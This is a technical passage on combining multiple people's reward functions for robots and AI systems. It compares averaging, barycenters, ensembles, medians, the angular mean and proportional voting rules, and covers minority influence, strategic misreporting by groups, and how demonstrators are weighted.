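The midpoint can also be something neither group would accept. A robot may learn to avoid an obstacle from some demonstrators who pass it on the left and others who pass it on the right. The simplest way to imitate them is to train the robot to predict the demonstrated action from its observations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* that the best prediction is then the mean of the actions, and that the mean of a left and a right detour points into the obstacle.

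This is an average of actions. Averaging reward functions over possible headings would keep one peak on each side, and the robot would take one of those two headings. The Wasserstein barycenter of those reward functions could instead peak straight ahead.

One might expect a penalty for collisions to prevent this, but it doesn't always. Suppose place 3 contains an obstacle and both groups give it a reward of −0.5, so their reward functions are (0, 1, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 1, 0). The added constant σ must then be greater than 0.5. With σ = 0.6 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the exact barycenter on the grid converts back to

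(0, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0).

The obstacle now has the highest reward, although both groups gave it the lowest. Averaging gives (0, 0.7, −0.5, 0.3, 0), which keeps the full penalty. With σ = 0.8, the barycenter ranks place 2 highest again, so whether the robot hits the obstacle depends on σ, a technical constant that neither group chose. A penalty of 1 or more would prevent the collision here, because σ would then have to exceed 1 and the obstacle's fused reward would be negative.

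Peng and colleagues avoid averaging by having a learned policy choose one passage past nearby obstacles. Their program computes the possible passages from the obstacles' positions, and the policy takes its previous choice into account so that the robot doesn't keep changing sides. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 96.5% of tests with familiar numbers of obstacles and 95.2% with unfamiliar numbers. Four other learning methods succeeded in at most 43% and 20%. The learned policy contributed to the result, since a simple rule that always took the computed passage closest to the goal succeeded in only 79.2% and 66.7% of tests.

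### When averaging finds a compromise

Averaging produces a compromise when some option scores well enough with both groups. If place 3 is worth x to each group and their favourites are worth 1, the averaged reward is x at place 3, 0.7 at place 2 and 0.3 at place 4. The robot goes to place 3 if x is greater than 0.7. With equal weights, x would only have to be greater than 0.5.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example with a natural compromise. An assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice:

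| Price | Duration |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours |
| $2 | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours |
| $9 | 1 hour |

Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of (−1, −9) on dollars and hours. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests (−9, −1). The first vector selects the $9 flight and the second the $1 flight. Their average, (−5, −5), selects the $2 flight, which neither vector selects on its own. As the weight on the first vector rises from 0 to 100%, the choice changes from the $1 flight to the $2 flight at 12.5%, to the $6 flight at 59% and to the $9 flight at 81%.

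Other compromises can't win, whatever weights the server uses. If place 3 is worth 0.4 to each group, it always scores 0.4 and loses to the favourite of the group with the larger weight, which scores at least 0.5. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several goals, describe this with the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved for one goal without making another worse. On a plot with one axis per goal, a weighted sum can find only the options where the front bulges outwards. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) tested a problem whose front curves inwards. In 100 runs with different weights, the weighted sum produced only the extreme solutions.

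Missing such a compromise may not matter if the groups accept a mixture. Going to place 2 on half the days and place 4 on the other half gives each group 0.5 on average, which is better than the compromise's 0.4. Missing the compromise matters more when people choose only once and can't reverse the choice.

Other formulas favour compromises. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested *Chebyshev scalarisation*, which compares each option with the best possible value for each goal, weights the shortfalls and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Suppose place 3 is worth 0.6 to each group. Place 2 leaves group B short by 1, which counts as 0.3 after weighting. Place 3 leaves group A short by 0.4, which counts as 0.28, so the robot goes to place 3. Averaging would have sent it to place 2. In Shah and Jeewa's experiments, how well both formulas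 worked depended heavily on the task, and learning often lost good solutions it had already found. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another formula that could in principle reach the missing compromises, but its training updates were far larger than the learning algorithm is designed to allow.

Averaging has an advantage over some of these alternatives when the evidence leaves the rewards partly undetermined. For example, we can't tell from someone's choices between pairs of options whether a constant has been added to all their rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers formulas that combine people's rewards for an option into one score. It proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. The theorem doesn't cover the barycenter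 or the Chebyshev formula, because both also use the rewards of other options. An added constant can still change the barycenter's ranking by moving its peak, but it doesn't affect Chebyshev shortfalls.

### Keeping the disagreement open

A server can return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose this for cases where two sources of evidence conflict and at least one is wrong. Bayes' rule, the usual way to combine evidence, multiplies the probabilities that the sources assign to each candidate reward function. When the sources conflict, every candidate gets a very low probability from at least one of them, so the result can be meaningless.

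They assume that the robot can learn more about the true reward while it acts. In the meantime it should do useful things without destroying its ability to pursue other goals later. They list four desiderata for the distribution:

1. It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
2. It should include intermediate trade-offs between features. In the flight example, any of the four flights might then be best, and the assistant should ask Alice.
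3. It should be informative about behaviour. If both sources lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely, even if one source has much larger weights.

These requirements conflict, because a distribution that includes more possibilities gives the robot less guidance about what to do. None of the seven methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare fully satisfies all of them. Five of the methods work in *reward space*, combining the weights directly without considering what behaviour they lead to. One of these, simple addition, fails the first, second and fourth requirements. It can also lose something the sources agree on. In the paper's example, each source would lead the agent to a state with a certain feature, but the sum leads it to a compromise state without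 that feature.

The proposed method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works in behaviour space. It draws a number b between 0 and 1 and simulates a set of trips, each following the first reward function with probability b and the second otherwise. It then fits a single reward function to all the trips with maximum-entropy IRL. Repeating this with new values of b produces the distribution of reward functions. If an agent follows any reward function in this distribution with the right level of randomness, its feature counts fall between those of the two original agents. If each of the five places has its own feature, the agent therefore visits a mixture of places 2 and 4 and never visits place 3.

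It follows that no reward function in the distribution gives a worse true return than the worse of the two originals. For groups, this means group A never does worse than if group B had made the decision. Averaging has the same property when the robot optimises perfectly, because otherwise B's preferred behaviour would score higher under the averaged reward. The barycenter does not have this property, since in the obstacle example it gives A a reward of −0.5, while B's choice would have given A zero.

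Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. No step is reversible. In one test, the first reward function rewarded only cake, with a value between 0.01 and 0.7, and the second rewarded only toast, with a value of 1. The ideal robot would make dough and then wait for guidance. When the two functions were simply added, the robot always made toast. MIRD and a variant that mixes weights feature by feature were the least likely to result in toast, although they sometimes made the robot do nothing.

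In another test, both reward functions assigned pasta a reward of 1, but one assigned 3 to cake and the other assigned 3 to toast. MIRD made dough, which ruled out pasta, while the variant saved the flour. The better choice depends on whether the sources might both be wrong about what Alice likes best.

The method works better for one person whose evidence conflicts than for two groups, because Alice can eventually say which flight she wants, while asking groups A and B more questions only confirms that they disagree. A distribution is also less useful than it seems if no further information is coming. A robot that simply maximises expected reward behaves as though it had only the average of the reward functions, so its behaviour again doesn't reflect the disagreement.

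### Grouping demonstrators by goal

Another approach is to group similar demonstrators and learn one reward function for each group. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces this to Babes and colleagues (2011), who used expectation–maximisation. The algorithm starts with a guess at each group's reward function. It calculates how probable each trip is under each function, and from this the probability that the trip belongs to each group. It then refits each group's reward function, giving more weight to trips that probably belong to that group, and repeats both steps. With clear demonstrations from groups A and B, it should end with one reward function that peaks at place 2 and another that peaks at place 4.

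A bad initial guess can trap the algorithm in a poor solution. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) therefore clusters the demonstrations by their features before learning begins, and proves that this gives a nearly optimal start if the groups behave differently enough.

Someone also has to decide how many groups there are. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the number grow with the data and shares some components across all the reward functions. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups similar trajectories first and learns the rewards afterwards. Its method doesn't need the number of groups as an input, and it outperformed an earlier method that does. But because it groups by trajectory, it might separate the household whose laundry rack blocked the hallway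 from one that wanted the same thing.

Groups can also reflect differences in skill. To account for this, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, sort trajectories by both reward function and *temperature*, which measures how randomly the demonstrator acts and is the inverse of the rationality parameter. Any reward function can occur with any temperature, so careful and careless demonstrators can belong to the same reward group. They prove that long enough trajectories determine both sets of groups, given a standard scale for the rewards and some further conditions.

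They applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. A model with four reward functions and three temperatures scored better on a standard statistical criterion than models with a single temperature. Younger birds more often belonged to a group that flew south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. This pattern fits existing theories of migration, but it can't confirm that the groups are correct because nobody knows the storks' real goals. The method also assumes that all demonstrators act in the same known environment, so it can't combine demonstrations from households with different floor plans.

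If each household has its own robot, the server can send that robot the reward function for the household's group, and no fusion is needed. If the groups share a thermostat, clustering reveals that they disagree but doesn't determine what temperature to set.

### Ensembles that match the disagreement

Sometimes the data don't record who made which choice. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) study this case for chatbots, where several people compare two answers and the data show only what share preferred each. They look for a small *ensemble* of reward functions with weights that sum to one. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between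 that weight and that share.

An ensemble of group A's and group B's reward functions, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, has no error when comparing places 2 and 4. A single reward function that ranks place 2 higher implies that everyone prefers it, which gives an error of 0.3², or 0.09. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP). But an ensemble with an error of at most ε always exists, and the number of reward functions it needs is proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many people there are.

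In tests on four data sets, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, and improvement levelled off at about six. The ensembles were built from an 8-billion-parameter language model by adding one reward model at a time to correct the remaining error. The comparison treats a single reward function as a fixed ranking. A single model could also predict a 70–30 split in preferences from the size of the gap between its two scores, but a chatbot trained hard to maximise those scores would still mostly give the majority's answer.

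Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, at some loss of calibration. At the strictest setting their theorem allows, an outlier in a perfectly calibrated ensemble is any function that disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best possible one. When people compare places 2 and 4, group B's function disagrees with 70% of them and group A's with 30%, so B's would count as an outlier and could be removed, even though 30% of people agree with it.

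An ensemble still needs a rule for using it, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists several. A chatbot can show answers from every member of the ensemble, combine them into a consensus statement, which is a compromise, use the member that best matches a user's stated preference, or pick a member at random according to the weights, which produces a mixture. Halpern and colleagues add that on some highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than a compromise or a mixture.

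Pairwise data may also not identify the compromise. Suppose half of a population ranks three options X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and Y is everyone's second choice. If the halves instead rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every pair still splits 50–50, but X is everyone's second choice. An ensemble built from either population would therefore be perfectly calibrated for both.

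## Does a minority get its share, and can a group gain by misreporting?

If a robot has a single choice to make and follows the larger group, the smaller group gets nothing. A system that makes thousands of different decisions could side with each group some of the time, and a group with 30% of the people might hope to win about 30% of the disputes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied averaging everyone's parameter vectors, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for the Moral Machine's self-driving car. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. This *sub-proportional influence* gets worse as the groups' views diverge. If the groups misreport their preferences, the minority may win no disputes.

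### Disputes as angles

The model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and the minority's share is α. Everyone in a group has the same parameter vector, of length one. A group with vector θ prefers option x to option y if θ·(x − y) is positive. The options come from a distribution that favours no direction in feature space, so x − y is equally likely to point any way.

Suppose the angle between the two vectors is φ. The groups disagree about x and y if x − y points to the positive side of one vector and the negative side of the other, which happens with probability φ/180°. At 90° they disagree about half of all pairs, and at 150° about five sixths. (In this section φ and β are angles, not the features and the rationality parameter.)

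To find the average, put the majority's vector at (1, 0) and the minority's at (cos φ, sin φ). The average is (1 − α + α cos φ, α sin φ), and its angle β from the majority's vector satisfies

tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so it ranks a pair as both groups do whenever they agree. The groups disagree on a fraction φ/180° of all pairs. The average differs from the majority on a fraction β/180° of all pairs, and on each of these it matches the minority. The minority's share of the disputed pairs is therefore β/φ, which the table gives in per cent.

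| Minority's share of the population | 45° apart | 90° | 150° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 29.1 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| 45% | 44.7 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 21.3 |

A 30% minority wins almost 30% of disputes when the two groups' vectors are 45° apart, but only one in eight at 150°. This is because only the direction of the averaged vector affects how it ranks options. When the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's mostly shortens the majority's instead of turning it. At 180° it only shortens the majority's vector, so the minority never wins.

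### Which disputes the minority wins

Suppose a self-driving car considers two features, the number of deaths and whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers. Both groups want fewer deaths. The majority wants to spare passengers and the minority wants to spare pedestrians, and each group cares about this as much as the number of deaths. The majority and minority vectors are then (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), which are 90° apart.

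With a 30% minority, the average is (−0.71, 0.28). The weight on deaths is unchanged, but the weight on sparing passengers is 40% of what the majority wanted. The car therefore spares the passengers unless sparing the pedestrians would save enough extra lives. When the groups disagree, the minority gets its way only if its choice also serves their shared aim of reducing deaths.

How often the minority wins depends on the dilemmas the car meets. The figure of 25.8% assumes that every direction of x − y is equally likely. If both outcomes always killed the same number of people, the minority would never win. Feffer and colleagues chose the symmetric distribution and the two uniform groups to simplify the analysis. They argue that the problem would remain if people within a group differed, but they don't calculate its size.

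### Steering the average

So far both groups have reported their true vectors. Now suppose each can report any vector of length one and wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its own true vector.

If the majority reports honestly, the minority can turn the average away from the majority's vector by at most arcsin(α/(1−α)), which is 25.4° for a 30% minority. It does so by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average, or 115.4° from the majority's. This misreport raises the minority's share of disputes from 29.1% to 56% if the groups' true vectors are 45° apart, from 25.8% to 28.2% at 90°, and from 12.5% to 16.9% at 150°. The minority gains by exaggerating its differences with the majority in the first two cases and by understating them in the third, where a less extreme vector turns the average further.

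The majority has even more power, because it can make the average point exactly along its own true vector whatever the minority reports. Its report has a weight of 1 − α, which is more than the minority's α, so it can cancel the part of the minority's vector perpendicular to its own and still leave a positive component in its own direction. For example, if an honest 30% minority's vector is 90° away, the majority only has to report a vector rotated 25.4° from its own, away from the minority's.

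Feffer and colleagues look for stable outcomes (pure-strategy Nash equilibria), in which neither group could gain by changing only its own report. If the average did not point along the majority's true vector, the majority would change its report, so the majority wins every dispute in every stable outcome.

A stable outcome exists if

φ < 180° − arcsin(α/(1−α)),

which is 154.6° for a 30% minority and 125.1° for a 45% minority. The minority then reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority turns its report just far enough the other way to cancel it. If the groups are further apart than the limit, the minority would do better to pull the average round the opposite side of the circle. The majority would then turn back, the minority would switch sides again, and they would never settle. The theorem doesn't cover groups that choose their reports at random.

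To misreport well, a group has to know roughly how large the other group is and what it wants. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the group's members don't need to coordinate if each knows the groups' sizes and the average's direction. They reason that if a group could do better, some member could do better alone, which isn't always true, but their conclusion seems right here. When the average lies between the two groups' vectors, every member of the majority gains by pulling it as hard as possible towards their own side, and together they outweigh the minority.

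It is less clear that people would misreport in this way. Visitors to the Moral Machine website were judging an imaginary car and had little reason to misstate their preferences. Organised groups that know the rule and have a stake in the result, such as patients' associations consulted about a transplant policy, might be more tempted.

### Medians reward honesty but not minorities

One remedy is a *strategy-proof* rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each weight separately. With two uniform groups, the result is the majority's weight vector. Nobody can gain by lying, since the majority already has everything it wants and the minority has no influence. Feffer and colleagues point out that this might be worse than averaging, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

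Few other strategy-proof rules exist. In *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, Jia (2026) considers people who each have an ideal point and want the result to be as close to it as possible in straight-line distance. Jia requires the rule to treat everyone alike, return any point on which all agree, shift the result by the same amount when all reports shift together, and prevent any one person from moving the result arbitrarily far. Jia proves that a strategy-proof rule with these properties must sort the reports along each of a fixed set of axes and pick the value at a fixed rank on each, such as the median or the third lowest. According to *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020), earlier researchers found that in two dimensions only coordinate-wise medians remain if the rule must also never choose a point when another would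 be better for someone and worse for nobody.

Choosing a rank other than the median doesn't make the rule proportional. If the rule takes the value one fifth of the way up the sorted list, a 30% minority decides every weight that it wants lower than the majority does, but none that it wants higher.

The coordinate-wise median has a further weakness when people care about rankings. Rankings depend only on a vector's direction, while Jia's theorem assumes that people care about straight-line distance. Suppose three people have unit vectors in a plane that point at 60°, −70° and 20°. The median of the first coordinates is 0.50 and the median of the second is 0.34, so the result points at 34°. If the third person reports 10.5°, the second median falls to 0.18 and the result points at 20°, the direction that person wants. So with more than two groups, the coordinate-wise median may not be strategy-proof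 for the kind of decision Feffer and colleagues study.

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as the point where the pulls balance if each person pulls towards their own reported vector with the same force. Its main advantage is that even a colluding minority can't fully control it, whereas a single person can put the average anywhere if reports can have any length.

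The geometric median is not strategy-proof, however. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure a person's gain from lying by how many times closer the result comes to their ideal, and prove that this gain has no limit in the worst case. With many voters whose reports come from a smooth distribution, the gain very probably has a limit, which depends on the distribution. The researchers also warn that lying could feed on itself, because the best lie shifts a person's report towards the issues on which the other reports are most polarised. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised still, until people effectively ignore every other issue.

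The geometric median lets each person pull on the result with the same force, but this doesn't give each group influence in proportion to its size. If 70% of people all prefer one point and the other 30% all prefer another, the geometric median lies exactly on the majority's point.

### Leaving it to chance

*Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and uses that person's vector. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when it decides the result. The minority's vector is chosen with probability α, so on average the minority wins a share α of the disputes. Feffer and colleagues write that this solves all the problems of averaging, but they also report objections. Economists have argued that it leaves too much to chance, and that one person's preferences shouldn't settle momentous decisions for everyone. People may also trust the judgement of colleagues more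 than that of a random member of the public.

How serious these objections are depends on how often the system draws a name. If it draws once and keeps the result for years, a 30% minority has a 70% chance of never winning a dispute. If it draws a new name for every decision, the minority will usually win between 21 and 39 of the next 100 disputes. But then two identical dilemmas can have different outcomes, which would be hard to explain to someone who lost.

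### Averaging the angles

In May 2026, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, proposed a rule that is proportional in the two-group model without using chance. Their *angular mean* is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. With two groups it minimises

(1 − α)β² + α(φ − β)²,

and the solution is β = αφ. The minority therefore wins a share αφ/φ = α of the disputes, whatever the angle between the groups. For a 30% minority at 150°, the angular mean is 45° from the majority's vector, whereas the ordinary average is 18.8° away.

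The angular mean of two vectors is also a weighted sum of them, but its weights differ from those used in averaging. For the minority to win 30% of the disputes at 150°, its vector must have 42% of the weight. Fewer people then get their way overall. In disputes at that angle, an average of 58% do under the angular mean, compared with 65% under averaging.

When the groups are direct opposites, the rule can give the largest weight to a feature that neither group cares about. Suppose the majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (−1, 0), so neither group cares about the second feature. For a 30% minority, the angular mean lies 54° from the majority's vector, at (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81), and a tie-break has to choose between them. Both vectors give the second feature the most weight. The minority wins its 30% of the disputes because this irrelevant feature decides many of them,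 effectively at random.

### What the guarantee covers

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group that makes up a share αᵢ of the population agrees with the angular mean on at least a share αᵢ of all comparisons, again provided that x − y has no favoured direction. The angle between the group's vector and the angular mean is therefore at most (1 − αᵢ) × 180°. They prove this by contradiction, showing that if the angle were larger, moving the mean round the far side of the circle towards the group's vector would lower the sum of squared angles.

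This guarantee is much weaker than the exact result for two groups, because it also counts comparisons on which everyone agrees. A group with 10% of the people is guaranteed agreement on 10% of comparisons, but a ranking made by tossing coins would agree with it on about half. Suppose 60% of people have a vector at 0° and two groups of 20% have vectors at 120° and −120°. The two smaller groups cancel each other out, so the angular mean is the majority's vector. Each smaller group agrees with it on a third of all comparisons, which satisfies the theorem, but whenever either group disagrees with the majority, the angular mean sides with the majority.

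The guarantee also holds only on average over many decisions. Baharav and colleagues consider systems that rank items in batches, such as patients waiting for a kidney. They prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch, although the expected shortfall shrinks as the batches get larger.

The theorems take people's vectors as given, but the angular mean gives groups a strong reason to misreport them. If a 30% minority's true vector is 45° from an honest majority's, the minority can report one 150° from the majority's. This moves the result to the minority's true vector, so the minority wins every dispute. Under averaging, it could win at most 56% by misreporting. The majority can also gain by misreporting. If an honest minority's vector is 90° from the majority's, the majority can report one 38.6° farther away and win every dispute. But it can't push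 the result more than 126° from the minority's report, so an honest minority at 150° would still win 16% of disputes. Under averaging, the majority could reduce that to zero.

### Two kinds of distance

Both the angular mean and the Wasserstein barycenter minimise a weighted sum of squared distances, but the angular mean uses distances between people's preferences and the barycenter uses distances between situations. In the earlier example of five places in a row, if 70% of households want place 2 and 30% want place 4, the angular mean is (0, 0.89, 0, 0.45, 0), which rewards places 2 and 4 but not place 3. With one feature per place, the two groups' vectors are 90° apart, and they would still be 90° apart if the smaller group wanted place 5. The barycenter has a single peak at 2.6, between the two groups' goals, and the peak would move to 2.9 if the smaller group wanted place 5.

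None of the results about shares of disputes therefore applies to the barycenter. In this example, the groups rank only one pair of places, 2 and 4, in opposite orders. If the barycenter may use only the five places, it puts all its mass on place 3 and ranks places 2 and 4 equally, so neither group wins the dispute. The angular mean ranks place 2 above place 4, and a robot that follows it goes to place 2 every time. A rule that is proportional over many different disputes can't help a minority that repeatedly loses the same one.

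### How far apart are real people?

Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on three sets of real preferences. They fitted one vector for each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data, 404 people who chose between hypothetical kidney patients, and 19 people who helped a charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide where to send donated food. The average angle between two vectors was 21° for the countries, 57° for the kidney data and 62° for the food data. The ordinary average and the angular mean were nearly the same in all three, at most 1.2° apart.

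The small angle for the Moral Machine data partly reflects the method, because a country's vector does not show disagreements within the country. In the kidney data, where each vector belongs to one person, the person worst served by the average agreed with it on only about 33% of comparisons. Baharav and colleagues report this as 134 times that person's entitlement, because one person in 404 is entitled to agreement on 0.25% of comparisons.

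To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features in each data set on which people's vectors varied most. For the kidney patients, these were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The next table shows their results, converted to the percentage of comparisons on which the worst-served country or person agreed with the collective ranking.

| Data, two features only | Entitlement | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
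|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 22 |
| Kidney | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 19 |
| Food Rescue | 5.3 | 10 | 15 | 8.9 | 30 |

The angular mean did better than the ordinary average on all three data sets and always met the entitlement. But on the first two, the worst-served voter disagreed with it on about 99% of comparisons, so the entitlement guarantees each voter very little when there are many voters. Proportional Sequential Borda did far better. It fills a ranking from the top, choosing the Borda winner for each position and then reducing the weight of the voters who contributed most to that choice. It doesn't have to follow a single set of weights, so it can balance the voters separately in each batch.

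Baharav and colleagues also repeated the two-feature tests with options that favoured particular directions, and the angular mean still met the entitlement. This is again a weak test for large electorates.

### Voting with a memory

Another approach is to keep every individual model and have the models vote on each decision, while tracking which models have won before. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules of this kind, in which every voter approves one or more options in each round and the rule picks one. The goal is that if a group with a share α of the voters agrees in every round, its members approve of about a share α of the decisions.

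Their *Method of Equal Shares* does this with imaginary money. Suppose ten voters face ten decisions, and seven of them always disagree with the other three. Each voter starts with one coin, and each decision costs one coin, split equally among the supporters of the winning option. For each decision, the rule picks the option that costs each supporter least, among those whose supporters can still afford it. Each of the seven pays a seventh of a coin per decision, so they run out of money after winning the first seven, and the other three win the last three.

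This method requires knowing in advance how many decisions there will be. Sequential Phragmén doesn't, and it spreads the wins more evenly over time by letting voters earn money at the same rate and choosing the option whose supporters can pay for it soonest. Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's votes on every decision in advance. It maximises a total in which each voter's first win counts for 1, their second for ½, their third for ⅓ and so on, and it satisfies the strongest of the four fairness conditions that Chandak and colleagues study.

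They tested the rules on Moral Machine data, using one model for each of 197 countries and a single combined model trained on 100 answers from every country. Random dilemmas produced little disagreement between countries, so they chose dilemmas that produced a lot. There were 100 decisions with 100 options each, and each country approved its favourite option. The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84% of decisions. The proportional rules distributed wins much more equally, and the countries near the bottom won more often.

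The combined model learned from pooled answers, so the experiment doesn't directly test parameter averaging. But it suggests that training on equal amounts of data from every country doesn't give every country equal influence.

Fairness of this kind may not make voters much worse off on average. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to ballots from elections in California and Colorado, treating each contest as one decision. Proportional Approval Voting distributed wins more equally than choosing the most popular option in every contest, and voters won almost as often on average.

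These rules are slower than using a single averaged vector, which matters in an emergency. The memory is also a problem. A fleet of cars would have to share a record of past decisions, and the same dilemma could have a different outcome next week because another group was due a win.

The rules are also not strategy-proof. Voters can withhold support from an option that will win anyway and save their budget for later decisions. Chandak and colleagues explain that earlier impossibility theorems apply to their setting, so no deterministic proportional rule there can be strategy-proof. Random dictatorship avoids this result only because it uses chance.

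## What decides how much each demonstrator counts?

Before combining reward functions, the server gives each demonstrator a weight αᵢ. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Under parameter averaging, demonstrator i adds αᵢθᵢ to the sum, so at equal weights a longer vector affects the result more. For example, the household that split its trips evenly had half the weight, but because it sent (0, 0), the average ranked every route as the other household did. Published work rarely calculates this kind of influence, so the figures in this section are new calculations from published formulas unless the text names a source.

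### Consistency looks like strength of preference

Maximum-entropy IRL learns the reward multiplied by the rationality parameter β, because only that product affects choices. Suppose two people dislike a dirty rug equally, but one takes the better route 73% of the time and the other 95%. Their log-odds of choosing it are about 1 and 3, so the second person's learned reward vector is about three times as long.

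A difference of this size can let a minority win most disputes. In the two-group model from the last section, a 30% minority whose vector is 90° from the majority's wins 25.8% of disputes if all vectors are equally long. If the minority's vectors are three times as long, it wins 57.9%, because its share times its vector length is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against the majority's 0.7. If they are a third as long, it wins 9%. Feffer and colleagues prevent this by letting groups report only vectors of length one.

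Giving consistent people more weight is useful if everyone has the same goal and some pursue it more reliably. It is harder to defend if people disagree, because a group that finds the remote control awkward loses influence for a reason unrelated to what it wants. A household can also easily gain influence by always taking its favourite route, even on days when it hardly cares. This lengthens its vector without misrepresenting which route it prefers.

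A long vector may also belong to someone who cares more, and researchers have to assume which explanation is right. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard model for learning from people's comparisons, where each person has their own utilities but everyone's choices are equally noisy. The model therefore treats any difference in consistency as a difference in strength of preference. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) instead gives all crowd workers the same rewards and each worker their own reliability. The overall scale is still unknown in that model, but the ratio of two workers' reliabilities can be measured because it equals the ratio of their log odds on the same pair. If each worker also has their own rewards, even the ratio is unknown.

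### Vectors with no natural length

An owner who takes the hallway on ten trips out of ten has no finite maximum-likelihood vector, because a larger gap in reward always fits the trips better. Millard and Baheri prevent this by subtracting ½λ‖θ‖² from each owner's objective, but λ then affects how much each owner counts. This owner's vector is 1.7 times as long as that of an owner who takes the hallway on nine trips out of ten when λ = 0.1, and 2.4 times as long when λ = 0.01.

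How much a demonstrator counts also depends on the number of gradient steps its learner takes. In the continuous tasks, Millard and Baheri's clients took between 25 and 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. If the learner for the nine-in-ten owner starts from zero and uses that rate, its vector after 25 steps is little more than a third as long as after 100, although the trips are the same. A household whose robot has a slow processor, and so completes fewer steps, would therefore count for less in the average.

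This problem is much larger in the Moral Machine data. With 23 weights and about 14 choices per person, the difference vectors x − z are usually linearly independent. Some θ then makes θ·(x − z) equal to 1 for every choice of x over z, which fits all of that person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a maximum-likelihood fit followed by a plain mean, and don't mention penalizing, capping or rescaling the length of θ. If the software did none of these, a voter whose few answers could all be fitted could have influenced the mean far more than one whose answers conflicted.

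Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work by Kim and colleagues that assumes voters' weights come from a common distribution. This assumption made predictions of Moral Machine choices more accurate, and a suitable distribution also keeps every vector finite. But it pulls the estimated weights of people who gave few answers towards the average, so those with unusual views appear more typical than they are.

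### What each way of rescaling assumes

The server could rescale every reward function before averaging. This preserves each person's ranking of the options but can change the combined ranking. Suppose group A, with 40% of households, wants the robot only at place 2, so its reward function is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Group B, with 60%, is equally happy with places 3, 4 and 5, so its reward function is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). In the table, a group's pull is its share of households times the gap, after rescaling, between its rewards for the places it likes and the places it doesn't.

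| Rescaling | What it makes equal | A's pull | B's pull | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Unit length | Sum of squared weights | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Range | Gap between best and worst place | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of rewards across places | 1.00 | 1.22 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Shift-and-normalise, σ = 0.1 | Total reward after the shift | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2 |

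Two of the schemes let the minority win because dividing by the length or the total spreads B's influence over three places, while A's stays concentrated on one. With shift-and-normalise, the result also depends on σ, and the robot goes to one of B's places when σ is above 0.6.

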